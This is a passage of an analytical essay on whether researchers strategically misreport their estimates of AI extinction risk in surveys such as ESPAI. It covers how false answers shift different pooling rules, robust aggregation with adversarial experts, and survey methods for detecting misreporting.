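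In the simplest version of the model, the legislator initially considers every belief the researcher could hold, from 0% to 100%, equally likely, and both sides dislike an error in proportion to its square. Suppose the researcher wants him to act as though the probability were 10 points higher than she believes. She can then credibly tell him at most whether her belief is below or above 30%. He acts as though the probability were 15% if she says "below" and 65% if she says "above". A researcher who believes exactly 30% would like him to act on 40%, which is halfway between the two, so she is indifferent between the messages. A researcher with a lower belief prefers to say "below", and one with a higher belief prefers to say "above".

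If the conflict were only one point, she could communicate up to seven ranges, but if it were 25 points or more, she could communicate nothing. This may understate how much people communicate in real life, where they sometimes tell the truth because they dislike lying. But it explains why a listener who knows a speaker's agenda may learn little from the difference between "10%" and "20%".

Readers may know a famous researcher's motives and discount his estimate accordingly, but they can't do this with a pooled estimate, which gives them a single number for 1,321 anonymous people. If they lower that number to allow for exaggeration, they also discount the honest answers, and if more people understated the risk than exaggerated it, the adjustment is in the wrong direction.

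Forecasters may also adjust their answers to look competent. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analyse this in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). Suppose the consensus forecast for inflation is 2%, an economist's private evidence points to 6%, and she gives the two equal weight. Her honest forecast is 4%. Clients who assume she is honest will infer that her evidence pointed to 6%. But she expects inflation to be around 4%, so she would look better informed if they thought her evidence had pointed to 4%. She can create that impression by forecasting 3%.

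A forecaster here has an incentive to stay near the consensus. Clients who recognize this will discount her forecast, and she will convey less than she knows. A contest that rewards only the best forecaster pushes forecasts away from the consensus, because a winner who agreed with everyone else has to share the prize. Economists have since looked for both patterns in real forecasts of events whose outcomes eventually become known.

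Forecasts of extinction are not scored, so the audience has to judge forecasters by other signs, such as whether they agree with respected colleagues. In a department where people consider 5% sensible and 50% cranky, a researcher has a reason to report a probability closer to 5%. At an organisation where 50% is normal, the same reputational motive would push her towards 50%.

### One answer among 1,321

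The weakest part of the theory is how little a participant gains by exaggerating. Puppe and Rollmann point out that when answers are averaged, one participant can change the result by at most the length of the scale divided by the number of participants. For the general extinction wording in 2023, that was 100 / 1,321, or less than a tenth of a percentage point.

| Number of answers in the pool | Effect on the mean of answering 20% instead of 5% | Largest effect one answer can have |
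|---|---|---|
| 1 (a named statement) | 15 points | 100 points |
| 5 | 3 points | 20 points |
| 22 | 0.68 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,321 | 0.011 points | 0.076 points |

AI Impacts reported that mean to one decimal place. A respondent who answered 20% instead of 5% would have had about a one in nine chance of changing the last digit.

If a respondent would pay $100 to raise the published mean by one point, the lie is worth about $1.14 to her in the survey of 1,321 and $68 in a panel of 22. She would need a much stronger dislike of lying to answer honestly in the panel than in the survey, where even a slight dislike could be enough.

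The same reasoning applies to the size of a lie. Suppose a respondent's discomfort grows with the square of her exaggeration. If she values each point of movement in the mean at *v*, and exaggerating by *d* points causes her *kd*²/2 of discomfort, her best exaggeration is *v*/(*kn*) points in a pool of *n* people. A respondent who would add 15 points in a panel of 22 would add only a quarter of a point in a survey of 1,321, which would disappear when she rounded her answer.

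We should therefore expect more strategic reports, and larger distortions, in small panels and named public statements than in large anonymous surveys. A named speaker also has a reputation to protect or promote.

One of several reasons to be cautious about the prediction is that a larger survey may attract more attention. The 2023 pool was 60 times the size of a 22-person panel, so if its mean had 60 times the influence on policy, the reward for a given lie would be the same in both. It's hard to say how influence grows with sample size, but journalists and politicians probably take a survey of thousands more seriously.

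People may also misjudge their influence. In the campus vote, only 12% of participants under the mean correctly assessed how much their vote had mattered, and very few underestimated it. A survey respondent who overestimates her effect could think a lie worthwhile when it isn't. People also often act when they have almost no chance of affecting a result. Puppe and Rollmann cite an estimate that a single vote had a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the 1992 US presidential election, yet millions of people voted. Someone who enters 90% to express alarm may likewise care little about her effect on the mean, so such reports needn't become rarer as the pool grows.

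Small panels and public statements have their own restraints on exaggeration. Members of a panel that debates for weeks may have to defend their numbers to people who know the subject well. Public figures who say 40% in one interview and 5% in another risk embarrassment, and listeners who know their motives can discount what they say. Anonymous respondents face neither problem, so they may have less to lose by lying, but they also have the least to gain.

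Researchers could test this prediction by asking the same people the same question anonymously and under their own names. If it is right, advocates of a slowdown should give higher numbers in public than in private, and people with a stake in reassuring the public should give lower ones. Similar answers in both settings would count against the prediction, though people who remembered their first answer might repeat it to stay consistent.

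## How far false reports move a pooled estimate

One exaggerated answer barely moves the pooled estimate from a survey of 1,321 people, but a hundred could move it a lot. How far they move it depends on the pooling rule and on the contamination share, the fraction of answers in the pool that don't report honest beliefs.

Let *e* be the contamination share. If an analyst knew both what each respondent believes and what they stated, she could replace the beliefs with the stated numbers and see how the pooled estimate changes. The change differs among the main pooling rules.

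- The arithmetic mean moves by *e* × *d*, where *d* is the average misstatement among the people who misreport. If a tenth of respondents believe 5% and say 20%, *d* is 15 points and the mean rises by 1.5 points.
- The geometric mean of odds follows the same formula on the scale of log odds. The average log odds move by *e* times the average misstatement in log odds, so if every misreporter multiplies her odds by *c*, the pooled odds grow by a factor of *c*^*e*. Going from 5% to 20% multiplies the odds by 4.75. If everyone believes 5% and a tenth of them say 20%, the pooled odds grow by 4.75^0.1, or about 17%, and the pool rises from 5% to 5.8%.
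- The median moves along the ranked answers. If a share *e* of respondents hold beliefs below the median and state numbers well above it, the published median is the (50 + *e*)th percentile of the honest beliefs. With 5% of respondents doing this, readers see the 55th percentile instead of the 50th. Whether the false answers are 60% or 100% makes no difference.

Misstatements in opposite directions partly cancel under all of these rules, so a pooled estimate can be nearly right even when many answers are false.

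### A pool in which everyone believes 5%

The simplest test is a group whose members all honestly believe 5%, of whom one in twenty misreports.

| What the misreporters say | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 5% |
| 20% | 5.75% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 5% |
| One in a million | 4.75% | 3.0% | 5% |
| Exactly 0% | 4.75% | 0% | 5% |

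If everyone believes the probability is *b*, a share *e* of false answers can raise the mean by at most *e*(1 − *b*) and lower it by at most *eb*. When *b* and *e* are both 5%, the mean can rise by up to 4.75 percentage points but fall by at most 0.25, a 19-fold difference. Someone who wants to lower the mean gains almost nothing by answering "one in a billion" instead of "one in a thousand".

The geometric mean of odds has no such floor. Each time the deflators divide their reported probability by a thousand, the pooled odds fall by another 29%. The pooled probability is 2.1% when they report one in a billion and 1.5% when they report one in a trillion. Inflators could likewise keep raising the pool by adding nines after the decimal point, but "99.9999999%" would look absurd for a future catastrophe, whereas some people sincerely give answers like one in a billion. In practice, this rule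 probably gives deflators more room to move the pool than inflators.

False answers don't move the median in this table because the honest answers all agree. With more disagreement, the median moves too. If the person who believes 2% in the earlier group (1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%) reports 99.9% instead, the median rises from 5% to 20%, the mean from 17.6% to 37.2%, and the geometric mean of odds from 7.7% to 42%. Dropping the highest and lowest answers limits the distortion but doesn't remove it. The trimmed mean still rises from 9% to 28.3%, because the analyst now drops the false 99.9% instead of the 60%, which counts toward the average.

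### Breakdown points

Statisticians often compare pooling rules by their breakdown point, the smallest share of false reports that can push a pooled estimate to any value. For quantities with no limits, such as a company's profit or loss, the arithmetic mean has the worst possible breakdown point, because a single false figure can move it to any value if the figure is large enough. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, which changes how the pooling rules rank.

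| Pooling rule | False answers needed, unlimited quantities | False answers needed, probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | One | All |
| Mean after dropping 10% at each end | Just over 10% | 90% |
| Median | Half | Half |
| Geometric mean of odds | – | One |

This measure is misleading because it makes the arithmetic mean look like the safest way to pool probabilities. The mean reaches 100% only if every respondent answers 100%, but each false answer moves it a little. A few false answers often leave the median unchanged, although a bare majority of respondents can set it to any number.

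If 1,320 people report 5% and the pool is the geometric mean of odds, one more person who wants to raise it to 50% would have to report a probability with nearly 1,700 nines in it. No survey form would accept that, but many accept 0%, and a single answer of 0% takes the whole pool to zero.

Replacing zeros with a small floor avoids this, but the result then depends on the floor. In the group where everyone believes 5% and one in twenty says 0%, counting the zeros as 0.1% gives a pooled estimate of 4.1%, and counting them as one in a million gives 3.0%. Nothing in the responses favours either floor.

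This problem came up in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where seven participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at exactly 0%. Among the other experts and superforecasters, the 5th percentile estimate was just under one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

Those two answers differ by a factor of about 620,000 in odds. If one member of a panel of 100 switched from the higher to the lower, the panel's arithmetic mean would fall by 0.37 percentage points, while its pooled odds would fall by an eighth. If seven members said 0%, replacing their answers with a floor of 0.1% would make the pooled odds 2.6 times as high as using a floor of one in a billion. Leaving out the seven avoids having to choose a floor but removes the most sceptical people from the pool. Some of them may have meant 0%, while others may have been rounding or protesting.

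### What false answers could have done to the 2023 survey

In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,321 respondents answered the general wording of the extinction question, and their answers had a standard deviation of 23 points. The standard error of the mean, which is how much the mean typically varies by chance between random samples, is 23 / √1,321, or 0.63 points. Ten respondents (fewer than 1% of the total) who believed 10% but reported 90% would have raised the mean by 800 / 1,321, or 0.61 points, which is about as much as sampling error typically shifts it. About 53 such respondents, or 4%, could have raised it by 3.2 points, the gap between the mean answers to the general and loss-of-control wordings.

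Many more false reports would be needed to explain why the mean of 16.2% is so far above the median of 5%. If everyone had believed 5%, a quarter of the respondents would have had to report 50%, or about 12% of the respondents would have had to report 100%, to produce that mean. Sincere disagreement is a much simpler explanation for most of the gap.

The median is harder to move because so many respondents answered exactly 5%. When AI Impacts considered whether unconcerned researchers had dropped out of the survey, it combined the three wordings of the extinction question and found that the 45th percentile was also 5%. That figure is just as useful for judging how far false answers could move the median.

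The honest median would be lowest if every false answer was inflated, landed above the published median, and came from someone whose real estimate was close to 0%. Replacing those answers with the real estimates would move *e*% of all answers from above the median to the bottom of the ranking, so the honest median would be the (50 − *e*)th percentile of the published answers. If all the false answers were deflated instead, the honest median could be as high as the (50 + *e*)th percentile.

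The question on the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence allows the fullest calculation. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of the 2,704 respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, about 38% put it at 10% or more, and about one in ten put it at 25% or more. The published median was 5%.

| Share of false answers | Lowest possible honest median | Highest possible honest median |
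|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | At least 5%, below 10% |
| 10% | Below 5% | At least 5%, below 10% |
| 20% | Below 5% | At least 10%, below 25% |

The honest median could be below 5% only if at least 7.8% of respondents, or about 211 people, believed less than 5% but reported 5% or more. It could be 10% or higher only if about 12% believed 10% or more but reported less than 10%. These are worst cases because they assume that every false report crosses the relevant threshold. A researcher who believed 20% but reported 60% would add to the share of false reports without changing the median.

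The bounds also depend on whose median the analyst wants. The table covers everyone's beliefs, including the hidden beliefs of those who misreported. An analyst who wants only the median of honest respondents can discard the false answers instead of replacing them with true beliefs, which halves the distance the median can move. Even if 10% of the answers were false, the lower bound would then be the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

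For the general extinction wording, the published figures give looser bounds on the honest median. The middle half of the answers spans 19 points, and the 25th percentile can't be higher than the median of 5%, so the 75th percentile must lie between 19% and 24%. Since people tend to give round numbers, the 25th and 75th percentiles are almost certainly 1% and 20%. If a fifth of the respondents misreported in the same direction, the honest median would still lie between those two figures. Deflation could also have hidden a higher median more easily here than in the question on long-run impact. At least 41% of respondents said 10% or more, so the honest median would be 10% or higher if fewer than 9% of respondents had lowered their answers from 10% or more to below 10%.

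By comparison, if 5% of respondents had believed the probability was 0% but reported 100%, they would have added five percentage points to the mean, almost a third of its published value.

The clustering of answers at round numbers protected the median in 2023 but made it fragile in the next round, when it only just reached 10%. If about 15 of the 1,489 respondents had said 10% but believed 5%, the median of honest answers would have been below 10%. A breakdown point of one half means that a minority can't take the median beyond the range of the honest answers, but a few people can still move it between two neighbouring round numbers.

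### The case for trimming

Theorists who study how to combine forecasts often assume that experts are honest, as Tang and Zhang do in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026). In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024), Guo and Kong instead ask how to pool answers when some experts are adversaries who may report anything.

In the main model, an event either happens or doesn't. Each honest expert receives one piece of evidence, "high" or "low", and reports it. The honest experts are equally accurate, but the organiser doesn't know how much their evidence overlaps. The adversaries know the truth, see everyone else's reports and can coordinate. The organiser sees only how many reports are "high" and must convert that number into a probability.

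Guo and Kong judge each pooling rule by its regret, which is its expected error minus that of an ideal analyst who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how the experts' evidence is related. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. For absolute loss, where the error is the distance between the pooled probability and the outcome of 0 or 1, that rule is a trimmed mean. If there are *k* adversaries, it drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averages the rest.

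If three of ten experts report "high" and the other seven report "low", a plain average gives 30%. With two adversaries among the ten, the trimmed mean drops two "high" reports and two "low" ones, which leaves one "high" among six, or 17%. If only two experts report "high", the trimmed mean drops both, since the adversaries could have supplied them, and gives 0%.

In their proof, Guo and Kong first construct a bad case in which the adversaries choose their reports so that the organiser sees only *k* or *n* − *k* reports of "high". Both counts can occur whether or not the event happens, so every rule makes mistakes, and they calculate the smallest regret that any rule could have in this case. They then show that the trimmed mean never has a higher regret than this in any other case, so no rule can have a lower worst-case regret than the trimmed mean.

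The regret is *s*(1 − *γ*)/(1 − 2*γ*), where *s* is the chance that one honest expert's evidence points the wrong way and *γ* is the share of adversaries. For an event with a prior probability of 50% and experts whose evidence is right 80% of the time, *s* is 0.2.

| Share of adversaries | Regret of the trimmed mean |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.225 |
| 20% | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.35 |
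| 37.5% | 0.50 |

The first few adversaries do little harm, but later ones do more and more. When 37.5% of the experts are adversaries, the organiser does no better than if she had ignored all the experts and said 50%, and above that share ignoring them is the best rule. The damage depends only on the adversaries' share, so fifty among 1,000 experts do as much as five among 100. A larger survey therefore gives no protection if the proportion of false answers stays the same.

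The organiser also has to know how many adversaries there are. Guo and Kong report that the regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in her estimate of that number. With 100 experts in the example above, five of them adversaries, dropping five reports at each end gives a worst-case regret of 0.21. Dropping none raises it to 0.24, and dropping ten at each end raises it to 0.22, so in this example trimming too much is safer than trimming too little.

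The result changes if the organiser squares the error, as the Brier score does. She then needs to know the event's prior probability and the experts' accuracy. Guo and Kong prove that if she knows neither, she can't do better than saying 50% every time. If she knows both, the best rule is a more cautious version of the trimmed mean. With five adversaries among the 100 experts, it gives 21% when five or fewer say "high", while the trimmed mean gives 0%. Nobody knows how accurate AI researchers are about extinction, so an organiser who cared about squared error couldn't use this rule.

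A more serious obstacle is that surveys such as ESPAI ask for probabilities rather than a choice between "high" and "low". When Guo and Kong allow experts to report probabilities, and allow some experts to know much more than others, a single adversary can make the whole pool useless. In their example, one expert knows whether the event will happen, and any number of others know nothing and say 50%. The adversary says 0% when the informed expert says 100%, and 100% when the informed expert says 0%. Either way, the organiser sees one answer of 0%, one of 100% and the rest at 50%, so she can't do better than 50%.

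That example is extreme, since no AI researcher knows for certain whether extinction will happen. But Guo and Kong also show that the damage depends on how much *k* experts could change the ideal analyst's conclusion. A pool is therefore most vulnerable when much of its information comes from a few people, because an adversary can imitate one of them and report the opposite. Trimming is a sensible defence if AI researchers are all about equally well informed, but it may discard the best-informed people if a handful understand the risk far better than the rest.

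Their theorem is also about predicting an event correctly, while the bounds on the ESPAI median are about what the respondents believe. A rule could recover those beliefs perfectly and still forecast extinction poorly.

### What trimming throws away

Guo and Kong's own experiment shows that a robust rule can do worse than plain averaging. They trained 100 image classifiers to decide whether a picture belonged to a chosen category and added adversaries to the group. When the adversaries always contradicted the majority, plain averaging did well with a few of them but got much worse as their number grew. Guo and Kong's rule for squared error did better throughout. But when a few adversaries answered at random, plain averaging beat that rule, because the rule guarded against more harmful adversaries than these.

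Readers of the online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* discuss two cases that show the difficulty. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets an excellent investment. Dropping the highest answer gives the right result.

In the second case, ten people estimate the probability that a person will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine consider the length of the sequence and say about 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19 contains it, and says 1 in 10. The ten numbers are the same as in the first case, but trimming now removes the only informed answer, and an analyst who sees only the numbers can't tell the two cases apart.

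The same uncertainty applies to the 2023 ESPAI. Using the median of 5% instead of the mean of 16.2% to guard against exaggeration also removes most of the influence of researchers who sincerely believe 60%. The researchers who had thought most about the subject didn't give lower numbers, so there is no obvious reason to treat the high answers as careless. Trimming the same number of answers from each end also shifts the estimate when honest answers have a long tail on one side. In the five-person example, trimming lowered the mean from 17.6% to 9% before anyone had lied.

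### The dispute over averaging odds

Forecasters disagree about whether to average probabilities or log odds, mostly for reasons unrelated to dishonesty. Those who favour log odds point out that the arithmetic mean barely changes when a very low answer gets even lower. Suppose an outsider says 10% and a well-informed insider says 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%. If the insider's evidence justified 1 in 10,000 instead, the mean would fall only to 5.005%. Averaging the log odds, which gives the geometric mean of the odds, would lower the pooled estimate from 1.04% to 0.33%.

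Averaging log odds also fits better with how people should respond to new evidence. If two experts at 10% and 50% both learn something that multiplies the odds by four, averaging their log odds gives 57% whether the analyst pools their answers before or after they update. Averaging the probabilities gives 63% if she pools first and 55% if they update first.

The essay argues for averaging probabilities instead. One objection to averaging log odds is that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. In one example, three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging their log odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A reader replies that the analyst can rescale the results to add up to 100%. But then the probability of the first outcome rises from 32.5% to 33.3% just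 because somebody asked about the other two, even though no expert has changed their mind.

The essay also considers a decision-maker who thinks that one of several experts is right but can't tell which. If one says 10% and another says one in a billion, and she has no idea whom to trust, she should give each an even chance of being right, which makes the probability about 5%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 95,000, which would lead her to a very different conclusion about how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

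The essay argues that one unreliable source can move an average of log odds by any amount, because log odds have no limits, but can't move a large arithmetic average of probabilities very far, because probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. This is a good reason not to apply the geometric mean of odds to raw answers that nobody will score. But inflators can still nearly double the arithmetic mean with one false answer in twenty, as the table for a group that believes 5% shows.

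Supporters of log odds reply that the choice should depend on which method forecasts best. One of the essay's readers simulated experts who all watched the same evidence accumulate but stopped at different moments. Those who stopped later knew more and tended to give more extreme forecasts, so averaging log odds worked better. Another reader reports that both log odds and medians do far better than the mean on the questions he cares about.

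Results from Metaculus also favor the geometric mean of odds, though the differences are small. On 847 questions with known outcomes, with more weight on recent forecasts, it had an average Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better). But Metaculus scores its forecasters, which gives them a reason to be accurate. The comparison also covered only forecasts from 1% to 99%, so nobody could lower the pooled estimate by reporting "one in a billion". An analyst could impose the same limits on answers about extinction, but that would raise every sincere 0.01% to 1%.

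## Detecting misreports when the true answer is never known

Every calculation so far has assumed a contamination share. An analyst with a real survey would have to estimate it, but the answers alone don't contain enough information to do so.

Suppose 100 researchers estimate the probability of extinction and ten of them say 90%. All ten may believe 90%, or all ten may believe 10% and want to alarm legislators. The analyst sees the same answers in both cases, although the mean of the researchers' actual beliefs is eight points lower in the second. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A larger survey would show more precisely how common answers of 90% are, but the analyst still couldn't tell how many were sincere.

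An analyst could rely on her own opinion of how honest researchers are. If she thinks that people who sincerely believe 90% outnumber those who would falsely report it by two to one, she will treat a third of the 90% answers as false. A more cynical colleague who thinks the ratio is one to two will treat two thirds as false, and nothing in the survey could settle their disagreement.

### How analysts catch unreliable raters elsewhere

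Misreports are much easier to detect when similar questions are asked repeatedly and their outcomes are known. If a weather forecaster says 90% on 20 occasions and it rains on only 12 of them, her forecasts are almost certainly too high, because an accurate forecaster would do that badly less than one time in a thousand. A single dry day would prove little, since an accurate forecaster who says 90% gets one every ten times on average. Even the full record doesn't show whether she is exaggerating or sincerely overestimates the chance of rain.

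Companies that pay crowds of online workers to label images have a similar problem with workers who make many mistakes or label at random. Guo and Kong describe two ways to find them. Managers can mix in images whose correct labels they know and see who gets them wrong. Without known answers, they can use a statistical model such as the one Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The calculation starts with the majority's label for each image and estimates each worker's error rate from how often their labels differ from the majority's. It then gives reliable workers more weight, re-estimates the labels, and repeats until the results stop changing much.

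The Dawid-Skene model needs workers who each label many images and whose mistakes are mostly unrelated. ESPAI respondents answered only two questions about extinction-level outcomes, and someone who wanted to cause alarm would presumably inflate both. The model also treats persistent disagreement with the majority as error, which is reasonable for labeling images but not for estimating a disputed risk.

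In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues did ask some questions with checkable answers, such as when AI would be able to fold laundry or build a payment website. Those forecasts will eventually show who is good at predicting AI progress. But a researcher can answer such questions honestly and still misreport her probability of extinction, which she has more reason to distort and which nobody can check.

### Outliers and clusters

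A common rule for spotting outliers takes the range that holds the middle half of the answers and flags any answer more than one and a half times that range's width above or below it. For the general extinction wording in 2023, the range almost certainly ran from 1% to 20%, so the rule flags every answer above 48.5%, including those from everyone who thinks catastrophe is as likely as not.

If the analyst converts the answers to log odds first, the same rule flags only those above about 97% or below about 0.008%. An answer of 60% is an outlier before the conversion but not after it, and the choice of scale has no bearing on whether the researcher answered honestly.

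A mixture model, which is more flexible, treats the answers as coming from two or more groups, each with its own typical answer and spread, and estimates the size of each group. An analyst might find that most respondents cluster around 4% while 6% of respondents cluster around 85%. To call that 6% the contamination share, she would have to assume that honest answers form only one cluster. But the second cluster could be researchers who sincerely accept a particular argument for catastrophe.

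Selection bias can also create a group of high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of ESPAI's general question. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5%, and at least half the audience chose 40% or more.

The researchers offer explanations that don't involve lying. The audience had chosen to attend, came from a different population, saw a slightly different question and picked ranges instead of typing numbers. AI had also advanced considerably in the two years since the ESPAI survey. If a tenth of a survey's respondents resembled this audience and the rest resembled ESPAI's, the mean would be 19.6% instead of 16.2%, and a mixture model might well identify that tenth as a separate group.

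The spread of the answers limits how many respondents could have exaggerated to an extreme. Answers to the general wording had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points, so at most 11.5% of them can have been 80% or higher, whatever the shape of the distribution. The share of respondents who inflated their answers to that level can't be larger than this. The actual share of answers that high is probably much lower, and anyone can count them in the anonymised data Grace and colleagues have published. This limit doesn't cover milder exaggeration, such as saying 20% while believing 5%.

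### Too many round numbers

Round numbers are probably a poor test for misreporting, though auditors sometimes treat an excess of them as a sign that somebody made the figures up. A respondent who picks a number for its effect may choose 50% or 90% over 37%, but honest answers are probably at least as round. Many people who sincerely answer 50% seem to mean only that they don't know, as Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999).

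A more specific test is to look for a cluster of answers at a publicized threshold. AI Impacts reports the share of respondents who said 10% or more, so people who want that share to be higher might answer 10% when they believe 8%. The analyst would then see too many answers at 10% and too few just below it.

Ordinary rounding leaves the same pattern. Suppose 100 people have beliefs spread evenly from 5% to 15%, and each rounds to the nearest multiple of five. Half of them report 10%, nobody reports 8% or 9%, and the share reporting at least 10% rises from 50% to 75%.

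The analyst could improve the test by comparing the pile of extinction answers at 10% with the one in answers about laundry-folding robots, where few people have an agenda. If the extinction pile were larger, the usual amount of rounding wouldn't fully explain it. People still might not be misreporting, since they may round more when they feel less sure.

AI Impacts uses the shape of the distribution to answer a different worry, that people who say 5% actually mean a minuscule chance. Many respondents gave answers well above 5%. If those answers were sincere but the 5% answers stood for tiny numbers, honest opinion would have a strange gap around 5%. If the higher answers also stood for tiny numbers, the confusion would have to be very widespread. This is a reasonable argument about confusion, but it doesn't help detect strategic answers, because a few inflated answers spread between 20%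 and 60% would leave no gap.

### Answers that contradict each other

Coherence tests check whether reported probabilities follow the rules of probability. Extinction from loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, which includes it. Because ESPAI assigned respondents to groups at random, the groups' average answers should follow the same rule, except for chance differences.

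A catastrophe caused by loss of control can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind, yet in 2023 the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the general wording. Grace and colleagues report that 51% of the loss-of-control group answered 10% or more, compared with 47% of the general group. Because so many answers were exactly 5% or 10%, this modest difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The difference is a little under two standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it.

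The 3.2-point gap between the means is harder to attribute to chance, because it was about 2.7 standard errors. Grace and colleagues also report means of 20.5% and 15.7% for 2022, a gap of about 1.8 standard errors. Combining the two years, with more weight on the larger survey, gives a gap of about 3.5 points, or 3.2 standard errors, so the wording itself probably raised the answers.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked separate groups of professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters gave a higher probability when the question also specified a Soviet invasion of Poland, even though the extra condition could only make the event less likely. A specific story is easier to imagine, and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" similarly describes how the disaster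 would happen, while "future AI advances" doesn't. The loss-of-control wording may also lead some people to assume that advanced AI will exist.

None of this reveals anyone's motive. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same share of people who wanted to mislead. If 5% of respondents in each group had believed the probability was 5% but reported 100%, both means would have risen by 4.75 points and the gap between them would have stayed the same. Campaigners who worry specifically about loss of control could have widened the gap by exaggerating more on that wording, but honest respondents could also have widened it if they found that wording more vivid. Coherence tests don't reveal motive either, because a careful liar can pass them and a sincere but careless respondent can fail.

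The survey also contains large contradictions on questions where respondents had no obvious reason to lie. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. A gap of more than 60 years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues don't know why.

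The researchers excluded impossible answers from 206 of 2,752 respondents (7.5%). These respondents had given a milestone a lower probability over a longer period, as if AI were less likely to have learned a skill within 20 years than within ten. It's hard to see what any of them could have gained. An analyst who treated incoherence as a sign of strategy would therefore start with a false alarm rate higher than many of the shares of strategic respondents she might hope to detect.

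The published data would allow a closer test that compares each person's answers to different questions. Someone who gave extremely bad outcomes 2% in the long-run impact question but put extinction at 60% might have exaggerated only on the question more likely to be quoted. But the gap could also come from how the survey asked the questions. The long-run question made her divide 100% among five outcomes, while the extinction question let her enter any probability. The extinction question also came at the end of the survey, after she may have spent several minutes thinking about other dangers from AI.

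### Asking people whether they misreported

A researcher could also ask people about their motives. AI Impacts gave people who declined the 2024 survey a link where they could explain why. Of the 12 who used it, two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, like support for slowing AI progress. Their comments explain nonresponse rather than misreporting, and 12 people are too few to represent the many thousands who didn't respond. But some people evidently consider how others will use a survey when they decide whether to take it.

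Few respondents would openly admit to giving a false number, so social scientists have developed ways to estimate how common a sensitive behaviour is without learning who engages in it.

In a list experiment, one random group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have attended NeurIPS", and reports only how many are true. Another group sees the same four plus "I gave a higher probability of extinction than I really believe". If the averages are 2.00 and 2.05, the extra statement is true of about 5% of respondents. The method works only if people count honestly and the fifth statement doesn't change how they treat the other four.

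Careless answers can produce the same difference. Someone who picks a number at random averages 2 when the choices run from zero to four and 2.5 when they run from zero to five. If a tenth of respondents did this, the experiment would show 5% of people misreporting even if nobody had.

List experiments are also imprecise. If the counts have a standard deviation of about one, researchers need roughly 1,570 people per group for a good chance of detecting a misreporting rate of 10%. For a rate of 2.5%, they need about 25,000 per group, which is more than ESPAI invited in total in 2023.

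Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, is more efficient. In one common version, each respondent privately rolls a die before answering whether she reported a probability she doesn't believe. She must say yes if she rolls a one and no if she rolls a six, and she answers truthfully on any other roll. If nobody misreported, about a sixth of the answers would be yes. If 20% are yes, the estimated misreporting rate *m* satisfies 1/6 + (4/6)*m* = 0.20, so it is 5%. About five out of six people who said yes would then have done so because they rolled a one, so anyone who said yes can plausibly attribute it to the die.

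With 1,321 respondents, that estimate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Detecting a rate of 2.5% would take about 4,000 people. Respondents would also have to trust and follow the procedure. If nobody had misreported but 5% of respondents ignored the die and chose yes or no at random, the estimated rate would be 2.5%. People who rolled a one but refused to say yes would lower the estimate.

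Both methods have a more basic weakness, which is that they hide who misreported but still reveal how many people did. A tax evader may confess once he knows that nobody can trace the answer to him. But someone who inflated her estimate to influence policy wants the published number to be credible, and a report that 10% of respondents had exaggerated would damage that credibility. She therefore has a reason to deny misreporting even in complete secrecy. A critic of the survey has the opposite incentive and could falsely confess to discredit it.

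Knowing the misreporting rate still wouldn't be enough to correct the average, because the error also depends on how much people changed their answers. If 5% of respondents inflated their answers by 15 percentage points each, the mean would be 0.75 points too high, but if they added 80 points each, it would be four points too high.

### Changing the incentive at random

A randomised experiment could avoid some of these difficulties. An organiser could tell a random half of the respondents that it will publish their answers under their names, and promise the other half anonymity. As with ESPAI's question wordings, any difference between the two groups' answers that is too large to be chance would come from what they were told.

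Comparing existing surveys can't replace such an experiment, because they have different respondents and somewhat different questions. A commenter under *Existential risk from AI survey results* noted that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower estimates than the survey reported there, which was also anonymous.

The difference between the random halves measures misreporting only if publicity changes nothing except people's willingness to state a false number. But named respondents might think harder, round less, or look up what their colleagues have said and sincerely revise their estimates. Publicity might also deter some people from taking part. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened ESPAI left without answering anything, and a first-page warning about names would probably have increased that number. The organiser should announce the condition only after people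 have started, then check that the two groups finish at the same rate.

Anonymity also doesn't deter respondents who want to raise the pooled figure, because they can do so just as well in secret. To test for this, the organiser could tell half the respondents, truthfully, that it will send their group's results to legislators. If the two halves gave different answers, strategic reporting would be a plausible explanation, though people might also answer more carefully when they expect legislators to see the results.

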